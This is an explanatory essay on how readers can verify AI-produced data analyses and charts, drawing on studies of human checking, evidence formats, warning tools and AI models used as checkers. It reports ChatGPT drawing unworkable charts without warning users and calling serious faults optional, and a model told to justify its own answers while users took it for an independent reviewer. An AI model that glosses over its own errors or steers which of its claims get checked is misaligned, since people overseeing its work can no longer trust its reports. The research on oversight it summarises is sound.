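*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) gives a protocol for almost any property that a program could decide quickly from a full list of the probabilities. The checker and the producer exchange four messages. The checker's sample, computing time and reading all grow roughly with √N, where N is the number of possible values, whereas redoing the analysis often takes a sample almost proportional to N. The protocol assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that nobody can find two inputs with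 the same hash. An earlier protocol, in *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum), doesn't need this assumption, but the checker's work can grow with N^0.99. For a million values, N^0.99 is about 870,000, so the reduction is mostly of theoretical interest.

A checker with no access to the population can't verify anything about it. To check a claim that all N values are equally common, the checker needs about √N draws, with or without the producer's help. The producer's answers don't reduce this number because the checker can work out for itself what an honest producer would answer if the claim were true. The slides also mention a result that proving a property can be strictly harder than testing it. However, *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) presents properties for which the checker needs fewer samples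 than a test without help, and the producer needs fewer than it would take to learn the whole distribution.

Better access to the data can help a checker more than a cleverer protocol. In *Interactive Proofs for Distribution Testing with Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues let the checker name two values and draw only from cases with one or the other, to learn which is more common. For properties that do not depend on the names of the values, the number of draws then grows only with a power of the logarithm of N. Comparisons alone do not show how many values occur, because every comparison comes out even whether 100 cards are used equally often or 10,000 are. The checker needs the producer's help to verify that number. A shop's database could easily supply such paired draws, but a finished survey usually could not.

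### By hand or with a program

A person with a calculator can do more of this than the mathematics suggests, as long as the numbers stay small.

| Check | What a person can do by hand | What needs a small trusted program |
|---|---|---|
| Spot check | Number the claims, draw some at random and look up the rows behind them | Recompute a mean or total over a long column |
| List comparison | Compare lists of about ten values | Compare a million values |
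| Lookup in uploaded data | Follow the steps for four values | Everything of realistic size |
| Rule with one cut-off | Count two groups in a few hundred cases | Check hundreds of cut-offs together |
| Many percentages | Check a few of them on a random sample | Check 1,000 of them on the same sample |
| Claim about a distribution | Mix in decoys and look at the labels | Count matching pairs in thousands of draws |

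The programs are short, about ten lines for the list comparison. Like any checking program, they should not come from the producer, and neither should the random numbers. If a reader asks the chatbot that wrote the report to pick five claims "at random", the chatbot controls which of its own claims get checked. Dice or a spreadsheet's random-number function are good enough for choosing claims, but a secret such as r needs a generator designed for cryptography, which most programming languages include.

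## How often do people catch errors in AI-made analyses, and what helps them?

A spot check protects readers only if they carry it out and recognise a false claim. Studies of people who analyse data with AI give reason to doubt that readers will do either.

### Do people check at all?

In the *Vibe Visualizing* study, Lee and colleagues gave 20 people without visualisation training a file each, about films or cars, and three tasks, such as showing an investor which film genres perform better. Participants worked with ChatGPT for as long as they liked and wrote down three to five findings per task. ChatGPT drew 178 charts across the 60 sessions. The researchers judged 22 of them unusable and another 20 barely usable, because a reader could learn little or nothing from them.

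Participants were still fairly satisfied and confident, averaging 3.93 and 3.73 on scales from 1 to 5, but their intention to verify the output averaged only 2.93. The researchers found just three attempts to verify data, mostly requests for ChatGPT's equations or for how it had combined the figures. They counted only requests typed into the chat, so they could have missed someone who checked a number in the file. The count could also overstate verification, since asking ChatGPT about its own work is hardly an independent check.

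Eight participants voiced scepticism about ChatGPT, including one who remarked that it can "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong", but their doubt did not lead them to check its work. Participants mostly reacted when a chart looked broken. They trusted ChatGPT when it had followed their instructions and when the chart seemed clear. Neither is a sign that the numbers are right, since the two film charts that showed opposite trends would have met both conditions.

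Participants drew fewer wrong conclusions than the number of bad charts suggests. They wrote down 11 factually wrong findings across 60 sessions, which is at most about 6% of the total because each session produced at least three findings. In ten of the 11 cases, participants had misread a poorly designed chart themselves rather than copied the error from ChatGPT.

Taking more control over the chart didn't reliably help participants. In 37 sessions they specified parts of the design or questioned the output, and in the other 23 they left these decisions to ChatGPT. The number of design flaws per chart did not differ detectably between the two groups. All the unusable charts came from the sessions with more user control, where people sometimes asked for unworkable designs and ChatGPT drew them without warning them. Noticing a problem also didn't guarantee a fix, since 11 of 16 attempts to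 remove clutter failed.

Professionals describe more careful habits. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 data visualisation practitioners from eight countries about their use of chatbots. Nearly all of them worried about errors, and they mentioned these checks:

| Check | Practitioners who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Look for visible errors | 8 |
| Spot-check some data points | 5 |
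| Compare summary figures, such as the minimum and maximum, with the source | 5 |
| Run the AI's code | 4 |
| Ask an AI to check | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both numbers) |
| Compare with the raw data | 3 |
| Read through the code | 2 |

People recalled these habits in interviews that lasted 28 minutes on average. The interviews don't show how often anyone carries out the checks or how many errors the checks catch.

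The most common habit catches only visible errors. One practitioner asked a chatbot to shade certain US states on a map, and it left one out. When asked to add the missing state, the chatbot also shaded the Eastern seaboard, and a later attempt added the Canadian provinces. Anyone who knows the map can see these mistakes. Another practitioner described code that runs but groups the data incorrectly and produces output that looks fine at first glance. Comparing the minimum and maximum with the source would often miss this error too. Reading the code might reveal it, but chatbots often return a chart without its code, and some of the practitioners do not program.

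### Warned, paid and still missing mistakes

People might find more errors in AI-made analyses if they had a reason to try. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave participants several reasons. The participants were marketing and sales professionals who had a degree but no professional experience in programming or data science. They reviewed eight AI-written analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical television company. Every task included a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing flaws, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

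The model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran code, then described its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu corrected any descriptions that did not match the code. Participants did not see the code, but the descriptions accurately reflected any flaws they missed.

In the first survey, ten people named 79 flaws, 72% of which involved technical content. They found real problems despite lacking technical training, but not reliably. Most missed that the AI had not accounted for holidays when it explained sudden peaks in sales, even though marketers know that holidays affect sales. In another task, nobody objected when the AI looked for the best level of spending only within the range the company had tried before.

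Participants spotted faulty logic more often than omissions. That fits the general difficulty of noticing what is missing, because readers have to think of the missing step themselves instead of inspecting one on the page.

The AI also reported some results in a form that was hard to judge. In one analysis, a model's sales predictions had a mean squared error of about 133,936,095, and few managers can tell whether that is good. The square root, about 11,600, is a typical error in the same units as the sales figures, so a manager could compare it with sales in an ordinary week. Several participants asked for concrete results or charts instead of measures like mean squared error.

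### Separated steps, alternatives and warnings

Virk and Liu's second survey tested two changes to the AI's description with 18 new participants. The first split the description into numbered steps so that each decision stood out. The second listed two alternatives under each step so that readers could see that the AI might have decided differently. Each participant reviewed four analyses with only the numbered steps and four with both changes.

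The clearest result came from a pricing analysis in which the user asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. When the analysis was written in ordinary paragraphs, 5 of 10 people noticed the error. When it was split into separate steps, 8 of 9 noticed, but only 4 of 9 noticed when the alternatives were shown along with the steps.

These samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the difference between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10, and 0.13 for 8 of 9 versus 4 of 9 (own calculations). Differences this large would not be very surprising if the format had no effect. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so more than the layout may have changed. Separated steps made a substantial difference only for this flaw.

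The alternatives had mixed effects. They often dealt with statistical methods that participants could not assess, such as a different type of prediction model, while the actual flaws were simpler. Participants found more flaws without the alternatives on tasks 2, 4 and 8, but far more with them on tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, even though the alternatives did not point to those flaws. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may encourage critical thinking in general.

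Virk and Liu alternated the two formats for each participant. If the formats switched with every task, the same nine people saw alternatives on the odd-numbered tasks and only the steps on the even-numbered ones. Those nine may simply have been better at finding flaws, which would also explain the result. Separating the steps is still a sensible default because it takes little effort, but the evidence that adding alternatives helps is weak so far.

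Software can also point out the steps worth checking. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI agent that cleans data and trains prediction models. Five people used the agent's raw logs, five used DiLLS (an existing tool that summarises logs in layers), and five used the researchers' own tool, MUSE. MUSE groups the log into stages, attaches warnings to suspicious steps, and lets users request a repair or a test at that point. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5.

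People completed 5 of 10 tasks with the raw logs and 9 of 10 with each of the two tools, MUSE and DiLLS. Their confidence did not follow their success, averaging 5.8 with MUSE, 4.2 with the raw logs and 2.6 with DiLLS. With five people per group, the exact figures mean little, but they are a reason not to treat a user's confidence as a measure of how well they have checked.

The DiLLS group also saw warnings from the same detection method but fixed only 0.8 on average, compared with 2.8 in the MUSE group. The MUSE group could act on a warning where it appeared, which evidently helped. Still, that group received 36 warnings in total, so if these averages are per person, it left more than half unfixed.

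More than half of all warnings concerned unverified assumptions about the data, such as what a column contains. But users requested only two revisions in response to warnings about the data's meaning or structure, compared with seven for warnings about how the agent had tested its model. Chen and colleagues suggest that people prefer warnings with an obvious fix. A warning that the column "gross" may hold domestic earnings has no obvious fix because the user must first find out what the column holds.

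### A passage or an explanation?

When people do check a claim, the kind of evidence beside it affects what they notice. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence in an online experiment with 162 people. Participants reviewed facts that the open AI model GPT-OSS 20B had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, marking each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, such as giving a study's location as Alberta instead of Scotland.

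One group of 54 people could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a standard keyword-search formula ranked as the best matches for the answer. A third group saw an explanation written by GPT-OSS 20B, which the researchers had instructed to justify the answer.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
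| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The three groups made about the same share of right judgements, and the small differences between them are not statistically significant. But a group can reach the same accuracy by being too trusting or too suspicious. The two derived rows separate these cases. Let a be the share of correct answers that people accept and d the share of wrong answers that they reject. If 30% of answers are wrong, then

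accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3d and acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − d).

Subtracting one from the other removes a and gives

d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

People with the full article caught (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or 74%, of the wrong answers. People with the AI explanation caught only about 40%. Irons and colleagues' own analysis of the wrong answers agrees with this order. The explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups, and the gap was larger with the paragraphs group.

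Suppose a reader performs at these rates while checking all 40 claims in a report, two of which are false. With AI explanations, they would miss both false claims 35% of the time. With retrieved paragraphs, they would miss both only 4% of the time, but they would also reject about six true claims, compared with at most one in a typical report with explanations (own calculations, assuming each judgement is independent). Retrieved paragraphs therefore suit readers who can recheck the claims they reject. If every rejection triggers an expensive investigation, the full article may be the better choice.

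Participants did not realize how many errors they were missing. Their confidence averaged 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. The explanation group did not trust its supporting evidence more than the other groups trusted theirs, but it trusted the AI that produced the answers much more than the other groups did. People with the full article judged answers that combined several points, such as a study's main finding, more accurately than people with the explanation. The groups did not differ on simple facts.

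Irons and colleagues suggest this is because finding the relevant paragraphs saves readers a search but leaves the decision to them, whereas an explanation also recommends a decision. They add that other kinds of explanation, such as one that argues both for and against the answer, might do less harm.

Hiding the AI's answer is another way to let readers decide for themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw AI suggestions with people who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing them, on 122 questions of which the AI got 76 wrong. People who saw the suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The sub-question group showed less sign of over-reliance, but it was not significantly more accurate where the AI was wrong, and it was 25 percentage points less accurate where the AI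 was right. Hiding a suggestion doesn't give readers the knowledge they need to answer correctly, and even people who saw a wrong suggestion and rejected it found the right answer only 29% of the time.

### From text to charts

Irons and colleagues used text in their experiment, so applying their results to charts is an inference. A retrieved paragraph is most like the rows or cells behind a claim, such as those that hover links highlight, and an AI explanation is like a caption or a paragraph of commentary. This suggests putting the rows for clinic H next to the claim that its wait more than doubled, instead of a paragraph explaining why the claim is plausible.

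Showing people a few rows works only for claims that those rows can prove. A few rows leave out too much to check a mean or a claim that something is absent from the data, just as three paragraphs can leave out what a reader needs to judge a long summary.

In the text task, a reader could see at once that a paragraph about Scotland did not mention Alberta. Values in a chart are easier to misread, and a chart can persuade people even when the claim beside it is wrong. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites evidence that even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could place too much trust in wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations. Nobody appears to have repeated Irons and colleagues' comparison using charts and their source tables, so the size of the effect for charts is unknown.

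The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the articles. A hospital manager checking figures on her own clinics would know and care more about them. But Virk and Liu's participants had relevant knowledge and a financial incentive, and they still missed flaws that their profession should have helped them see.

### AI models as chart checkers

An AI model might check the work before people do, but ChatGPT did this poorly for its own charts in the study by Lee and colleagues. It did not identify any of the 42 unusable or barely usable charts as a problem. For 30 of them, it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional, and for the other 12 it did not mention the fault.

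Newer models read charts well. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on 53 questions about 12 charts, modelled on a standard test for people. Each model scored higher than the general public on between 40 and 47 of the questions. Judging whether a chart is misleading was much harder for them. Seto and colleagues showed the models 2,855 charts with a known fault and 285 charts with the fault removed. They gave the models a list of possible faults with definitions and asked which, if any, applied.

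| Model | Chart-reading questions answered correctly | False flags on 285 corrected charts | False flags per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 250 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91% | 418 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 625 | 2.2 |

The model with the lowest reading score raised the fewest false alarms and was best at naming the real fault. Its reading score is probably too low, because the model often explained its answer instead of giving only a letter, and the marking program counted such replies as wrong.

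A user who checked every flag from Gemini 3 Flash would have investigated about two false ones for each corrected chart. Some of these flags may be defensible, since the most common one was that the chart was too small, which is partly a matter of taste. Seto and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so their results can't be used to compare the models with human reviewers.

All three models did badly at recognising inappropriate calculations in bar, line and area charts, and selective use of data in line charts. Better image reading may not be enough to fix this, because a line chart of total film budgets looks the same whether the reader needed totals or means, and a chart doesn't show the years its producer left out. To find either fault, a checker needs the source file and the question the chart was meant to answer.

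Models do better at describing what is visible. In *ChartFI*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) had models describe 896 complex charts from research papers. The share of statements faithful to the chart was 95% for GPT-5.4 and for Gemini 3 Flash, and 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a sample that they checked by hand, 16 descriptions contained 938 points to verify, or about 59 each. At that length, an error rate of 5% means around three errors per description.

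An AI judge produced these percentages. Wang and colleagues tested it on the 16 hand-checked descriptions, a small sample, and it found 88% of the errors. Their F1 score of 0.91, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, implies that about 94% of its flags were correct. This result is much better than the one for misleading charts, but the task was easier because the judge compared specific statements with an image instead of looking for anything that might mislead.

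The judge did best when it compared the original description directly with the chart. Splitting the description into separate facts sometimes lost part of the meaning. For example, "significantly increase" became "increases", so the check no longer covered the size of the change. Checking with model-written code caused other errors. One program accepted a claimed cluster of points if a single point lay in the right area. The models also had to read the data off the image before the code could test anything, which would be unnecessary with the source table.

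For some design faults, a conventional program is a better checker than a language model. *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?* (Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small open models could find rule violations in the code of 2,000 charts. Draco, a program that stores design rules as logical constraints, supplied the correct answers. The best model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored almost perfectly on several simple rules but had an F1 score of 0.04 on two rules about overlapping points and bars. Much larger models would presumably do better, but a program such as Draco applies its rules the same way every time, and people can examine those rules, so it could take over part of the defender's job.

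Models can also check the data for errors before anyone draws a chart. In *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026) planted five errors in 100 records of emergency calls and prompted GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find and repair them. All four detected a missing value. Only GPT-5 detected, without hints, that the time in a call's description differed by an hour from the one in the time column. It was also the only model to detect that different places had the same map coordinates, but it could not repair that error. No model repaired a row in which a stray comma had shifted values into the wrong columns.

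Finding an error doesn't always reveal the correct value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in the missing value with "Unknown", although every other entry in the column was 1, which made 1 a safe guess. If a waiting time had been missing instead, no pattern in the file could have established what it was. The experiment was exploratory and used one small file with one planted error of each type.

These error rates describe particular models that have all since been surpassed, and a new release can make such figures obsolete within months. The findings about people will probably last longer, but they also depend on the AI. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 30% of the answers were wrong. If only 10% had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, at 92%, compared with 89% for the full article and 84% for the retrieved paragraphs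 (own calculation). That group would still have missed 60% of the errors. As AI systems improve, overall accuracy will become an even worse measure of how well people check, so studies will need to report how many of the wrong claims people catch.

### When does a second model add evidence?

The participants who saw AI explanations had read that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, GPT-OSS 20B wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was instructed to justify each answer. Despite these instructions, it sometimes explained that a wrong answer was wrong, but participants were mostly reading defenses of the answers that they believed were reviews.

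A second model's approval is more useful the less often it approves false claims. Suppose 5% of the statements in a report are false. If the checker approves everything, 5% of the approved statements are still false, so its approval adds no information. If it catches 88% of false statements, as the judge in the test by Wang and colleagues did, and rarely rejects true ones, only about 0.6% of the approved statements are false (own calculation).

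That calculation assumes that the checker catches the same share of this producer's errors as it did in the test. Wang and colleagues took their test descriptions from several models, including fairly weak ones. When a model checks its own work or that of a closely related model, the remaining errors may be the ones it cannot detect. If the producer and checker both interpret the column "gross" as worldwide earnings, their agreement is no evidence that this interpretation is correct.

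Kashireddy and colleagues divided the work among five agents, including one that reviewed the detected errors and another that inspected the repaired file. This did not consistently improve the results. In several cases the first agent failed to detect the error, and the reviewer did not correct the omission. The inspecting agent did catch one serious mistake, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to a corrupted postcode by deleting the whole row. The inspecting agent had the original file and instructions to compare the numbers of rows and columns before and after the repair, a check that a few lines of ordinary code could also have done.

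A second model used to check an analysis should receive the source file and the question, and work out its own answer before it sees the first model's answer or commentary. A model from a different developer is less likely to make the same mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still share some. Before relying on the second model's approval, users can plant a few known errors and count how many it finds.

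An objection from an unreliable model can still be useful if it includes evidence that a person can quickly check. Suppose a checking model reports that the file contains a ninth clinic that is missing from the chart, and gives its row number. A person can look at that row in a few seconds, so little time is wasted if the model is wrong.
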